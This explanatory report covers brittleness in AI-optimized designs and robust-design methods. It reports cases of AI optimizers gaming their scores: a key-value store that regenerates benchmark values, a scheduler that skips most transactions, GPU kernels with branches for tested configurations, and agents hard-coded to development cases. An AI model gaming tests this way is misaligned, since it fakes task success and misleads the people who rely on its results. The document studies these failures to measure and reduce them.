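# Brittle AI-Optimized Designs and the Robust-Design Methods That Can Reduce Brittleness

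## How an AI optimizer uses a score function

An AI optimizer is a loop in which a model proposes designs, a score function rates them, and the model uses the scores to propose new ones. The design can be a program, a scheduling rule, a GPU kernel (a small routine for a graphics processor), a circuit or a wing section. The score function is ordinary code that tests the design under chosen conditions and returns a number. The loop optimizes only that number, so it can produce a brittle design, one that does very well in the tested conditions and badly in others that are just as plausible. Engineers struggled with brittle products long before AI, and the methods they developed in response are called robust design.

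AI optimizers have spread fastest where grading a design takes little computation. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) find in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* that successes so far have been mostly in problems such as bin packing, vehicle routing and scheduling, where evaluation is fast and reliable.

### The loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, uses large language models to rewrite programs. Google has used it to improve scheduling in its own data centres, among other things. The user supplies an evaluation function and a starting program, and marks the parts of the program that the system may change. The starting program has to run, but it can be as crude as a one-line function that returns a constant (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). It can also be a good existing method. The related system in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) starts its bin-packing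 search from Best Fit, a textbook heuristic (a fast rule that gives good but not provably best answers) that puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it.

The system then repeats a cycle. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from these programs and their scores. A language model generates edits to the parent. The system applies them to produce a child program, runs the child through the evaluation function, and stores it in the database with its score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, with the better programs becoming parents and the language model supplying the mutations. The database also preserves some variety so that the search does not settle too early on one idea.

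Evaluating a candidate can take a lot of computing. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single one. Users can reduce the total by arranging the tests in stages of increasing difficulty, so that a candidate reaches the later stages only if it did well enough in the earlier ones.

OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, also has an initial program, an evaluator and a number of iterations. Its evaluator can return error messages, compiler warnings and profiling data along with the score, and these also go into the next prompt. The language model therefore receives fairly detailed information about how a program behaved in the test, but no information about how it would behave under other conditions.

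When the budget runs out, the user takes the program with the highest score f(x) among the run's candidates x₁, x₂, …, xₜ. Researchers often launch several independent runs and keep the best result. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) gave each of three search methods forty runs of 200 proposals on each task, so each method had 8,000 attempts per task to raise the same score.

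### From many costs to one number

Write x for a design and s for a scenario, meaning one set of conditions in which the design runs: a workload, an input size, a temperature, a flight speed. Running x in s produces a cost c(x,s), and lower is better. The cost could be a delay, an error rate or the drag on a wing. A typical score function takes a set N of scenarios, the nominal scenarios, gives each a weight w(s), and adds up:

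J(x) = Σ w(s) · c(x,s), summed over the scenarios s in N.

The optimizer looks for the x with the lowest J. AlphaEvolve can only maximize, so Google Cloud's user guide *Scoring approaches* tells users to return the negative of any value they want to minimize. Maximizing −J is equivalent to minimizing J.

A score can combine the results of many runs. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026), agents write solvers for a factory problem in which 100 or 200 jobs pass through 20, 40 or 60 machines. Each evaluation runs a solver ten times on each of 60 problem instances, so the score combines 600 results. The time limit for a run is 0.03 seconds multiplied by the number of jobs and the number of machines. If every run used its full time, one evaluation would take 30 hours of processor time, which is a good reason to keep N small. The job-shop scheduling task in *AgenticEvolve*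 has five scenarios, two with machines busy 85% of the time and three with machines busy 95% of the time. The scenarios at each level differ in how generous the due dates are. The score would be the same even if a scheduling rule performed very badly with machines busy 99% of the time.

In the formula, every scenario outside N has weight zero. Inside N, a good result in one scenario can offset a bad one in another, at a rate set by the weights. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to a problem in algebraic geometry, cautions that the meaning of a result is inseparable from the test set, the penalties and tie-breakers in the score, and the stopping rule. The same caution applies when an AI optimizes a scheduler or a wing.

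### Three faults behind a good score

A good score can be misleading because of overfitting, exploitation of the score, or a quantity that the score omits. These problems need different fixes.

Overfitting is tuning a design to the tested scenarios. The scores accurately measure the right thing, but the design achieves them by relying on a feature that the tested scenarios happen to share. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) report an example in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, where AI agents write key-value stores, simple databases that return the value stored under a given key. On a recorded workload from Meta, one store gained 17% in throughput (operations per second) by dropping its hash function, which turns arbitrary keys into memory addresses, and using each key directly as an address. This worked because the test software had renumbered the keys as consecutive whole numbers.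 With text keys, or with numbers far apart, different keys would land on the same address and the store would return wrong data without reporting an error. A rerun with the keys in a random permutation exposed the problem.

Liu and colleagues note, however, that if the keys really will be consecutive integers in use, the shortcut is legitimate specialization, and the specification should mention it. So nobody can tell from the code alone whether a design is overfitted, because that depends on the scenarios the design will meet.

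An optimizer exploits a score when it raises the score without serving the score's purpose. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) reports an example from the same project that co-author Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described at a conference. After about twelve iterations without progress, a key-value store suddenly became about six times faster. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the routine that reads values. The benchmark, YCSB, computes each test value from the key and a small seed. The store had become faster by keeping only a 16-byte seed for each key, instead of the value itself, and recomputing the value at every read. It still passed the correctness tests because it returned the right bytes.

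The speed came from fitting everything in memory. One of the team's specifications has 250 million keys with 100-byte values and a memory budget of 8 GB. The values total 25 GB, so most of them have to be stored on a slower disk. At 16 bytes per key, the total is 4 GB, which fits. The store really was fast, but it was useless to anyone whose data did not come from the benchmark's own generator.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, traces this failure to two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. In this case, nobody had written that a store must keep whatever values its clients supply, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that it had not occurred to them either. The model gap is the difference between the conditions that the tests assume and the conditions of actual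 use ("model" here means a picture of the environment, not a language model). The predictable test values created this gap. Closing one gap does not close the other. Unpredictable values would have made this particular program fail, because it could no longer have produced the right bytes, but the requirement would still have been missing when the next shortcut came along. Writing the requirement down would not have made the benchmark's values harder to compute.

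The case is borderline, and its discoverers have classified it in two ways. Liu and colleagues classify the regeneration of values as "workload overfit" because it relies on a regularity in the test data. Krentsel and colleagues call it reward hacking, the usual name for exploiting a score.

A transaction scheduler from Oved and colleagues is a better example of exploitation without overfitting. The task was to order 100 database transactions so that the last one finishes as early as possible. The score was one million divided by (1 + finishing time). The checking code confirmed that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them appeared. One program scheduled a single transaction in each workload, skipped the other 99, and scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. The best program that scheduled every transaction scored 4,386. A third program dropped about 45 transactions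 from one workload, completed the other two workloads, and scored 4,973. This 13% gain over the complete schedule is less likely to raise suspicion than the score of 21,277, because it looks like ordinary progress.

Testing on new workloads would not have exposed either program, because leaving out work shortens the schedule for every workload. In practice, this distinguishes exploiting the score function from overfitting, which tests in suitably different scenarios can reveal. A program that exploits the score function keeps scoring well until someone fixes the function.

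An omitted quantity is one that nobody scored. Suppose each design also has a memory use m(x,s) that does not enter J. The optimizer will then accept any increase in m in exchange for even a tiny reduction in c. OpenEvolve can sort its programs by memory use, but only if the user's evaluator measures it. When Liu and colleagues asked for a store within an 8 GB memory budget, the first workable version took up 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the test. Their specification had not asked for spare memory. Once they added a field for it, the same agent left about 15% free.

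Fortunately, a crash exposed that omission. Every store in the project also stops all writing while it saves a checkpoint. The requirements did not rule out long pauses and no score included them, so the team discovered the problem only when it reviewed the finished designs for production use.

Testing more scenarios, or even all of them, does not make up for a missing requirement. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a tester can run every one, which leaves nothing to overfit. But those tests do not check the circuit's timing, power consumption or heat tolerance unless someone adds them to the requirements. Each quantity added to the score also needs a weight, and Google Cloud warns that AlphaEvolve will optimize a secondary measure at the expense of the actual goal if that measure has too much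 weight.

Robust-design methods change which scenarios the score function runs and how it combines the costs. They address overfitting, and therefore the model gap. They can protect a quantity the score omits only after someone starts measuring it, and they do very little to correct a score that rewards the wrong thing.

### A running example

The table below gives invented scores for three designs, S, M and R, in four scenarios. The scores could be milliseconds per request, so lower is better. We assume that the score measures the right thing, so overfitting is the only danger. We use the same table in later sections to test each new objective.

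| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% | |
| Design S | 10 | 16 | 30 | 80 | 14.20 |
| Design M | 12 | 13 | 18 | 30 | 13.04 |
| Design R | 15 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 15.12 |

The true average weights each cost by how often its scenario occurs. For S, it is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 16 + 0.08 × 30 + 0.02 × 80 = 14.2.

A score function that tests only scenario 1 gives S a 10, M a 12 and R a 15, and the optimizer returns S, which has the lowest and therefore best score. But M is better by 1.16 when the scores are averaged over all four scenarios, weighted by probability. In that average, S is better than M by 1.4 in scenario 1 (two units, 70% of the time) and worse by 0.6 in scenario 2, 0.96 in scenario 3 and 1.0 in scenario 4, even though scenario 4 occurs only one time in fifty.

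A score function can cover most of the use and still favor the wrong design. If it tests scenarios 1 and 2, weighted by how often they occur, it covers 90% of use but still ranks S (11.33) ahead of M (12.22). Adding scenario 3 raises coverage to 98% and puts M (12.69) ahead of S (12.86), though a little measurement noise could reverse that order. The weights matter as much as the coverage. With equal weights on scenarios 1 and 2 alone, M (12.5) already beats S (13). Testing in stages can bring the error back. If scenario 1 is used as a first stage with a cut-off at 11, M and R are eliminated before anyone tests them in scenario 4.

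R has the worst average of the three, and no weighting by frequency will select it. Its cost is 50% higher than that of S in the most common scenario, but it never rises above 17, while that of S reaches 80. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what a cost of 80 means in practice. It may be a delay that few visitors notice on a web page, or a missed deadline in a machine controller.

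## How AI-optimized programs perform outside the tested scenarios

To find out whether a design is brittle, a tester has to run it in scenarios that the score function left out. The tester can set some scenarios aside before optimization starts and run only the finished design in these held-out scenarios to measure a failure rate. The tester can also search for regressions, which are scenarios where the new design does worse than the existing design it would replace (the baseline). This search produces a list of failures but no failure rate. In 2026, researchers published a large audit of each kind. Tests of bin-packing heuristics and AI-built agents provide further evidence.

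### GPU kernels in a held-out configuration

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) held back one scenario for each of 22 GPU-kernel tasks. Ten of the tasks, introduced in *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026), are scientific computations such as Fourier transforms and fluid simulations. The other twelve are cryptographic. Many are building blocks of zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. All the kernels run on Apple graphics processors.

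Each run started from a working kernel. In every round a language model (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5) proposed a revised version, and the test software ran it in three configurations. For the Fourier transform, these were cubes with sides of 32, 64 and 128 points. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the speeds in the three configurations, as fractions of the most that the hardware could sustain. The score was their geometric mean,

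(f₁ · f₂ · f₃)^(1/3),

or zero if any output was wrong. The new kernel replaced the current one only if it scored higher. Most runs lasted 10 to 15 rounds. The model saw its speed in each tested configuration but received no results from the held-out one, in which Gallego measured the final kernel after the search. The instructions did require kernels to work for any parameter values they received, so the held-out configuration was a fair test of what the models had been asked to write.

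Of 65 completed runs, 53 made the kernel at least 5% faster in the tested configurations. A gain counted as transferring if the kernel still produced correct output and ran at least 5% faster in held-out scenarios. Of the 53 gains, 37 transferred and 16 (30%) did not. The failure rate was similar in cryptography (9 of 32) and scientific computing (7 of 21).

Of these 16 failures, two kernels gave wrong answers in the held-out configuration, ten ran more slowly than the starting kernel, and four ran at about the same speed. So in 12 of the 53 cases (23%), a user in the held-out configuration would have been better off keeping the original. Eight of the ten slower kernels lost only 3% to 12% of the original speed, and the smallest of these losses could be measurement noise. *Metal-Sci* reports that held-out speeds could shift between sessions by tens of percentage points of the hardware limit,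 depending on the chip's temperature and cache state, so Gallego compared kernels only within one session. The other two slower kernels ran at 0.34 and 0.23 times the original speed, and noise is unlikely to explain losses that large.

The table shows a selection of results. Speeds are multiples of the starting kernel's speed.

| Task | Model | Tested | Held out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Fourier transform (fft3d) | GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | Slow method for untested sizes |
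| Sumcheck | Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | Fast path only for the tested case |
| Binary-field multiplication | Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 | Subroutine overflows the registers |
| Table lookup proof | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong output | Wrong constant in untested code |
| Bucket scatter | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 | Assumes evenly spread data |
| Number-theoretic transform | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 | Memory already at its limit |
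| Elliptic-curve multiplication | Opus 4.7 | 2.70 | 2.71 | Gain transfers |

### Why sixteen speedups did not transfer

Gallego attributes nine of the 16 failures to code tuned for the tested configurations, usually through a branch, and two to errors in code that the tests never ran. Three more came from strategies that suited the test data, and the other two were harmless.

The Fourier transform is the clearest example of a configuration branch. GPT-5.5 wrote a separate fast routine for each of the three tested side lengths and sent every other length to a direct method, whose work per line grows with the square of the length. At the held-out length of 256, the direct method needs 256 multiplications for each output value, while the starting kernel needs eight stages of its fast algorithm, so the direct method does roughly 32 times as much arithmetic. The optimized kernel was almost three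 times faster than the starting kernel in the tests but more than four times slower on the larger cube.

Sumcheck, a step in many zero-knowledge proofs, multiplies d tables of numbers together. Every tested configuration had d = 2. In its fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a special path for that value, which it described as "the benchmark case". The path used three multiplications per pair of entries and no loop. The held-out configuration had d = 3 and used arithmetic modulo a different prime. It therefore used the general path, where speedups no longer affected the test results, and ran 10% slower than the original. The instructions had forbidden hard-coding parameter values, but the special path did not break this rule because the kernel read d at run time and then checked whether it was 2.

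A kernel can be tuned to a configuration without any such check. In a kernel for multiplication in binary fields, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared subroutine so that each thread keeps a small lookup table. This doubled the kernel's speed in the tested mode, which uses three copies of the subroutine per thread. The held-out mode uses 15 copies, which no longer fit in the processor's registers, its fastest storage, so the kernel ran at a third of its original speed. The model never mentioned the held-out mode in ten rounds of reasoning, and its code contained no suspicious comparisons for a reviewer to find.

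The two hidden errors are more dangerous because the kernels return wrong results without warning. One was in a table lookup task that can use either of two primes. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code for both, but the tests used only one. In the code for the other prime, a constant of about nine billion was off by 5, so the held-out outputs were wrong. GPT-5.5 wrote the correct constant for the same task and kept a 27-fold speedup in the held-out configuration. The other error was in a statistical sampling program. Opus 4.7 wrote versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and used the 32-dimensional version for every other size. With 24 dimensions, the covariance of the samples was about ten standard deviations off target.

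Bucket scatter shows how a kernel can depend on the data instead of a parameter. The task adds many points to buckets, and a number attached to each point determines its bucket. In the tests these numbers were uniformly random, so the points spread evenly. In the held-out configuration, about 38% of the points went to a single bucket. Gemini 3.1 Pro had assigned each bucket to one processing lane, which works well when every lane has a similar amount to do. With the uneven data, one lane had to process the crowded bucket alone, and the kernel's speedup fell from 6.87 to 1.02. Opus 4.7 had reserved space for the number of points it expected per bucket, with a slow method for any overflow. Its kernel's speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18, which still clears the 5% threshold, so the kernel counts among the 37 successes despite losing most of its gain.

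The scoring method favored another of the data-fitted strategies. In a simulation of magnetic spins, Opus 4.7 produced a kernel that ran at 0.96 times the original speed on both of the larger tested grids. Its overall score still rose by a factor of 1.13, which implies that the smallest grid ran about 1.57 times faster, since (1.57 × 0.96 × 0.96)^(1/3) ≈ 1.13. The kernel was also slower than the original on the held-out grid, which was one of the larger sizes.

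In the two harmless cases, the new kernel was a real improvement, but it was no faster than the old one on the held-out configuration because both moved data as fast as the memory allowed.

The count of 16 is based on measurements, but the division by cause involves some judgement. Gallego had an AI auditor assign the causes, citing a specific piece of code or measurement as evidence for each, and checked its work. A second AI auditor, which did not know the first one's answers, examined 21 kernels and agreed with the first on 15. Most disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether a small loss was noise.

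### Leaked test conditions and successful transfers

The 30% failure rate counts four kernels as successes even though they were tuned to the held-out test. The instructions for three cryptographic tasks mistakenly named the held-out configuration. In four runs, the model wrote a dedicated branch for it, and all four kernels passed. If these kernels are not counted as successes, the number of successful transfers drops from 37 to 33 of 53, or 62%.

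To test the leak's effect, Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the original instructions and once with the held-out configuration removed from them. With the leak, four of the nine final kernels contained a branch for the held-out configuration. Without it, none of those four branches appeared. GPT-5.5 still tuned for one held-out setting it had not been told about, a 32-byte hash width, because that is a standard size. It tuned the other widths equally well, and the kernel passed.

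The effect on the results was much less clear. Seven of nine kernels passed with the leak and eight of nine without it. On one task, a transform used in lattice cryptography, GPT-5.5's held-out speedup fell from 2.31 with the leak to 0.68 without it, and Gallego concludes that the leak had hidden a failure. But the other two models failed that task with the leak and passed without it. Each condition had only one run per model, so chance could account for much of the difference. The experiment is good evidence that models use leaked test conditions, but it doesn't reliably show how much this inflates the pass rate.

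Many of the speedups held outside the tested scenarios. Opus 4.7's kernel for elliptic-curve multiplication reads the modulus from its input and uses it throughout, with no branch for any particular curve. Its speedup was 2.70 on the tested curve and 2.71 on a different one. In a plasma-physics task, all three models kept roughly their full speedups, between 1.86 and 2.91, on the held-out grid. Even on sumcheck, where two of the three models produced kernels that were slower than the original, GPT-5.5's speedup was 10.1 in the tests and 4.28 outside them.

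These results all come from one type of chip, the Apple M1 Pro, and almost all from a single run for each combination of task and model. Gallego repeated three Opus 4.7 runs. The hash-chain run again produced a kernel that kept its full speedup in the held-out configuration, 17.6 times in both settings. The binary-field run found no improvement the second time. The sumcheck run again produced a kernel that was much faster in the tests but 11% slower in the held-out configuration. This kernel had no branch for d = 2. Instead, the model had optimized the arithmetic for the tested prime but not for the other prime.

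The failure rate is imprecise because there were so few runs. If the 53 gains were independent, 16 failures would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 44%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the three models worked on the same tasks.

### Searching for workloads that favour the original

Testing a program on a single held-out configuration can miss weaknesses that appear in other configurations. In *AICHILLES*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore built a tool that actively searches for weaknesses. They collected 30 evolved programs by taking the highest-scoring program from each combination of three AI optimizers (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram), two language models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6) and five computer-systems tasks. The tasks were ordering database transactions, routing data between clouds, arranging table rows so that a language model can reuse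 earlier work, balancing the load inside a language model, and placing several language models on a group of GPUs.

For a given workload, nobody may know the best possible schedule or placement, so it is hard to say whether a program's answer is bad in absolute terms. The tool uses the original human-written program as the standard of comparison. It runs the original P and the evolved program P′ on the same workload and records solution quality q, running time t and peak memory m for P, and q′, t′ and m′ for P′. It reports a weakness if at least one of these conditions holds:

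- P′ crashes or returns an invalid result, and P does not.
- t′ > Fₜ · t, where the user chooses the factor Fₜ.
- m′ > Fₘ · m, where the user chooses the factor Fₘ.
- q′ < q.

A workload that is equally hard for both programs does not count.

The tool extracts workload parameters, such as the number of GPUs, from the score function's code. An AI agent then infers which values are valid and which combinations make sense. The tool checks this description by running sample workloads on P and revises it if P fails.

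Four agents then search for workloads, one agent for each condition. Zhou and colleagues used separate agents because a single agent, after finding one crash, tended to keep producing variations of it. Each agent modifies earlier workloads and favours those that widen the gap between P′ and P. The tool also records how often each line of P′ runs, and it skips workloads that repeat a pattern it has already seen. At the end, it groups the failing workloads by the function that dominates the run and counts each group as one weakness.

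The search found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory, 7 in correctness and 6 in solution quality. One transaction scheduler that AdaEvolve produced with GPT-5 had nine of them. All six programs for placing models on GPUs had at least one weakness, but the search found none in the load balancer that AdaEvolve produced with GPT-5.

Of the 49 findings, 36 concern time or memory, and much of this is because the score functions omitted these quantities. According to Zhou and colleagues, only two of the five score functions account for running time, and none accounts for memory. The test workloads were also too small to reveal time and memory use that grows quickly with size.

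#### Placing models on GPUs

The placement task, called Prism, shows how such drawbacks arise. Each GPU must hold several language models and leave enough memory for caching their work. The pressure on a GPU is the total request load of its models divided by its remaining cache memory. The score rewards placements that keep the highest pressure on any GPU low. The original 45-line program sorts the models by pressure and puts each one on the GPU with the lowest current pressure among those with enough room. This takes about M · G steps for M models and G GPUs.

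OpenEvolve's version has 66 lines and considers the pressure that each possible placement would produce. For every candidate GPU, it also scans all the others to calculate a penalty for imbalance, so the number of steps grows as M · G². With 100 GPUs, the original makes about 100 checks per model and the evolved program about 10,000. Engram's version has 456 lines. It tests many orderings and placement rules, then tries to improve each result by moving and swapping models between GPUs, recalculating the pressure every time. This raised the score on the test workloads. But a cluster may need a new placement whenever demand changes, and the old placement stays in use while a slow program runs.

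The evolved rules can also produce worse placements. OpenEvolve's program ranks models by pressure multiplied by size, so a small model with a heavy load may be placed only after the best positions are taken. That ranking suited the test workloads, but the original objective does not call for weighting by size in this way. Zhou and colleagues argue that Engram's program can get stuck too, because it accepts only moves that help immediately. However, their tool found no quality weaknesses in any of the Engram programs, so the evidence against OpenEvolve's rule is stronger.

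#### Balancing experts

Some language models divide their work among specialized components called experts. Heavily used experts become overloaded, so the serving system makes extra copies of them. The original balancing program assigns one copy at a time, giving it to the expert with the highest load per copy and then recalculating the loads. AdaEvolve, working with Claude Opus 4.6, sped this up by assigning copies in batches. Its program calculates the loads once per batch and gives one copy to each of the most heavily loaded experts, up to 20 at a time.

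With 8 experts and 288 places for copies, the list can contain only 8 names, but the program still tries to read 20 and crashes. The original program handles the same input correctly.

Assigning copies in batches can also reduce quality without causing a crash. Suppose three experts have loads of 90, 20 and 10, with one copy each, and there are three more copies to assign. The original program gives all three to the first expert, whose load per copy falls from 90 to 45, then 30, then 22.5. A batch of three gives one copy to each expert, which leaves the first expert's load per copy at 45, twice as high as with the original program. Zhou and colleagues found that the evolved program fell further behind the original as the number of experts and layers increased.

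#### What a list of failures leaves open

An adversarial search proves that failures exist, but it does not measure how often users would encounter them. For example, an input with 8 experts and 288 places is valid, but it averages 36 copies per expert, a setting that a particular operator may never use. Zhou and colleagues also tried random workloads and several standard testing methods for six hours each, and none found a quality weakness. Workloads that trigger these weaknesses are therefore probably uncommon within the permitted ranges, although real workloads are not uniformly random and could cluster where the weaknesses occur.

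The running example shows why the frequency of each scenario matters. Suppose design M is to replace design R. An adversarial search would correctly find that M is worse in scenario 3 (18 against 16) and scenario 4 (30 against 17). But these scenarios make up only 10% of use, and M still has the better average, 13.04 against 15.12. If scenario 4 rises from 2% to 20% of use and scenario 1 falls from 70% to 52%, the averages become 16.28 for M and 15.48 for R, so R is the better choice even though the search would find the same failures.

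### Bin packing and AI-built agents

Bin-packing programs have been tested on a much larger collection of scenarios, though they came from older optimizers. In the online version of the problem, items arrive one at a time and the program must put each into a bin immediately. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested three heuristics from FunSearch, a predecessor of AlphaEvolve, and two from a system called Evolution of Heuristics. The original evaluations had been narrow. The one for Evolution of Heuristics, for example, used 30 problem instances, all with item sizes drawn from Weibull distributions.

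Sim and colleagues compared FunSearch heuristics with five textbook heuristics on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. They measured how many more bins each heuristic used than a theoretical minimum, the total item size divided by bin capacity. Best Fit, the fullest-bin rule, ranked first overall and was best or tied for best on all but two datasets. One FunSearch heuristic ranked second and was close to Best Fit on most datasets. Another ranked eighth out of ten but was the best on one dataset, so it may be worth using for that type of problem.

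The third FunSearch heuristic was last on every dataset, including one with Weibull-distributed sizes. It had evolved on sizes of this type, though with different parameters, so training on the right type of data evidently did not guarantee good performance. One of the heuristics from Evolution of Heuristics was the best of the ten on the same dataset.

The overall ranking gives every dataset equal weight, whether it has 10 instances or 3,840. Other weights could change the middle of the ranking, but probably not the top or the bottom, because Best Fit and the third FunSearch heuristic held their positions on almost every individual dataset. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) reports that no earlier research had examined why evolved heuristics beat the textbook rules. Without knowing why, users have little basis for predicting where a heuristic will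 stop working.

In these bin-packing tests, as in the kernel audit, most of the new scenarios differed systematically from those used in the search. Gains can shrink even without such a difference. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other AI agents. In five of the 25 tasks, the coding agent received a working agent, edited it and saw its score on a set of development cases. The version with the highest development score was then tested on held-out cases from the same pool. Five models attempted each of these five tasks, making 25 runs.

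The average gain was 13.1 points out of 100 on the development cases and 1.8 points on the held-out ones. Thirteen of the new agents did better than the agent they started from, nine did worse and three scored the same. Only five of the differences were statistically significant, and two of those were losses.

Wang and colleagues found code written for particular development cases in 14 of the 25 runs. On the PinchBench benchmark, for example, two DeepSeek models had their agents look for keywords in each task and follow a prepared procedure for the matching category. These procedures, which covered the categories in the development cases, raised the development scores by 8.1 and 59.4 points but lowered the held-out scores by 15.2 and 15.1 points. Development gains would shrink somewhat on held-out cases even without such code, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly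 due to luck.

Another *AgentSWE* result looks more dramatic but is harder to interpret. In ten tasks, the coding agents had to build an agent from scratch, given a written requirement and two development cases. Eleven of the 50 runs ended with development scores of at least 90, but these agents averaged only 9.9 on the held-out cases. The held-out cases deliberately tested parts of the requirement that the development cases did not cover, so a low score can mean either that the agent was overfitted to the development cases or that the coding agent never built some of the required functions. Adding development cases did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues compared two development cases with four on two tasks, with three runs for each condition. The average held-out score stayed about the same on one task (34.3 with two cases and 33.2 with four) and fell from 33.5 to 15.2 on the other.

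Repeated runs varied widely. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts at one task under identical conditions. This variation is a reason to be cautious about ranking models by robustness from a single run per task, including any ranking drawn from Gallego's kernels.

### How far the rates generalize

The studies support a general warning about relying on scores from the search, but their specific percentages are much harder to apply elsewhere. A large gain in the tests is no safer than a small one. In Gallego's audit, the speedups that failed to transfer ranged from 1.09× to 36.5×, and those that transferred ranged from 1.06× to 46.0×.

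A transfer rate depends on which scenarios the tester holds out. Gallego chose many of the configurations to expose likely shortcuts. The held-out elliptic curve, for example, changes the modulus, a related constant and the length of the numbers at the same time. If the held-out sumcheck configuration had been a new table size with d still equal to 2, Opus 4.7's kernel would probably have passed. The 30% failure rate therefore applies only to these particular changes. A user's chance of having a problem also depends on how often the user's conditions resemble the held-out ones.

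The count of 49 weaknesses is even less suitable as a rate, because it depends on how long the tool searches, which workloads count as valid, what slowdown the user tolerates and how the tool groups failures. Dividing 49 by 30 programs gives about 1.6 weaknesses per program, but that figure comes from one search procedure, and a better one could find more in the same programs.

The results also come from particular optimizers and score functions. Gallego's loop kept one kernel at a time and tested it in three configurations. A loop that used hundreds of test configurations, or that measured memory and running time, could produce fewer failures, while a longer search against the same three could produce more.

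None of these studies gave human engineers the same task, score function and incentive to raise the score. The human-written programs they used for comparison were mostly general-purpose rules or plain starting versions, which nobody had tuned to the tests. Engineers also write fast paths for common sizes, and some of their programs would presumably fail in held-out configurations too. The studies therefore measure how brittle these AI-optimized programs were, but they cannot show whether engineers under the same pressure would have written less brittle ones.

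## Why selection favours designs tuned to the test

An AI optimizer can end up with a design that suits the test too well even if no proposal includes a special case for the benchmark, because picking the best score out of many is enough to cause this. Feedback between rounds can make the effect much larger. A big enough random sample of scenarios fixes both problems, but it does not help if the sample comes from the wrong conditions or the score leaves out something that matters.

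### The best of many noisy scores

A measured score is a true value plus an error. Some of the error is measurement noise, such as variation in timing, and some comes from the choice of scenarios. Repeating the measurement on the same scenarios averages out the noise but not the scenario error, because a design that happens to suit those scenarios scores too high every time. In one task from Oved and colleagues, each evaluation draws a new random workload, so they retested the best program of each run to remove the effect of lucky workloads.

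Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the winner's score is too good on average even if every individual score is unbiased, meaning right on average. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out in a few lines, compares the winner w with the truly best design b. Let V be a measured score and v a true one, with higher scores better. Then V(w) ≥ V(b), because w has the highest measured score, and v(w) ≤ v(b), because b is truly the best. Therefore

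V(w) − v(w) ≥ V(b) − v(b).

The right-hand side averages zero because b is the best design whatever the measurements turn out to be, so the winner's overstatement on the left must average zero or more.

If all the designs are equally good and their scores have independent, normal errors with standard deviation σ, the highest score overstates that design's true performance by an average of 0.85σ with three designs and 1.54σ with ten. The overstatement then grows slowly, to about 3.2σ with 1,000 designs and 3.9σ with 10,000. Testing in more scenarios reduces σ. If each score is an average over N independent scenarios, σ is the standard deviation for a single scenario divided by √N. For the top-scoring of 1,000 designs, the overstatement is then roughly 1.9 single-scenario standard deviations with three scenarios and 0.3 with a hundred.

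These figures are for the worst case, in which no design is really better than another. When the true values differ, the best design wins more often and the overstatement shrinks. It shrinks less than the original paper reported, because that paper's simulation contained an error. In the correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the overstatement for three designs whose true values lie one standard deviation apart is 0.54σ, not 0.22σ, even though the best design wins 73% of the time. Errors that all designs share also matter less, since an unusually easy workload raises every score without changing the ranking. Programs that descend from the same parent probably share much of their error, so 3.2σ is probably too high for 1,000 of them.

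The running example produces the same effect without a normal distribution. Suppose the score function picks one scenario at random, with probability equal to its share of use. Each design's score is then right on average. If scenario 1 comes up (70% of the time), S wins with a 10. In scenario 2, M wins with a 13, and in scenarios 3 and 4, R wins with a 16 or a 17. The winning score averages 11.22, but the winner's true cost averages 14.06, so the score understates it by 2.84 on average. Picking M every time would give the user a lower average cost of 13.04.

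Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the overstatement in loops where a Qwen language model rewrites its own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving arithmetic problems (GSM8K). In each generation the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of test items. The final score on this set exceeded the accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

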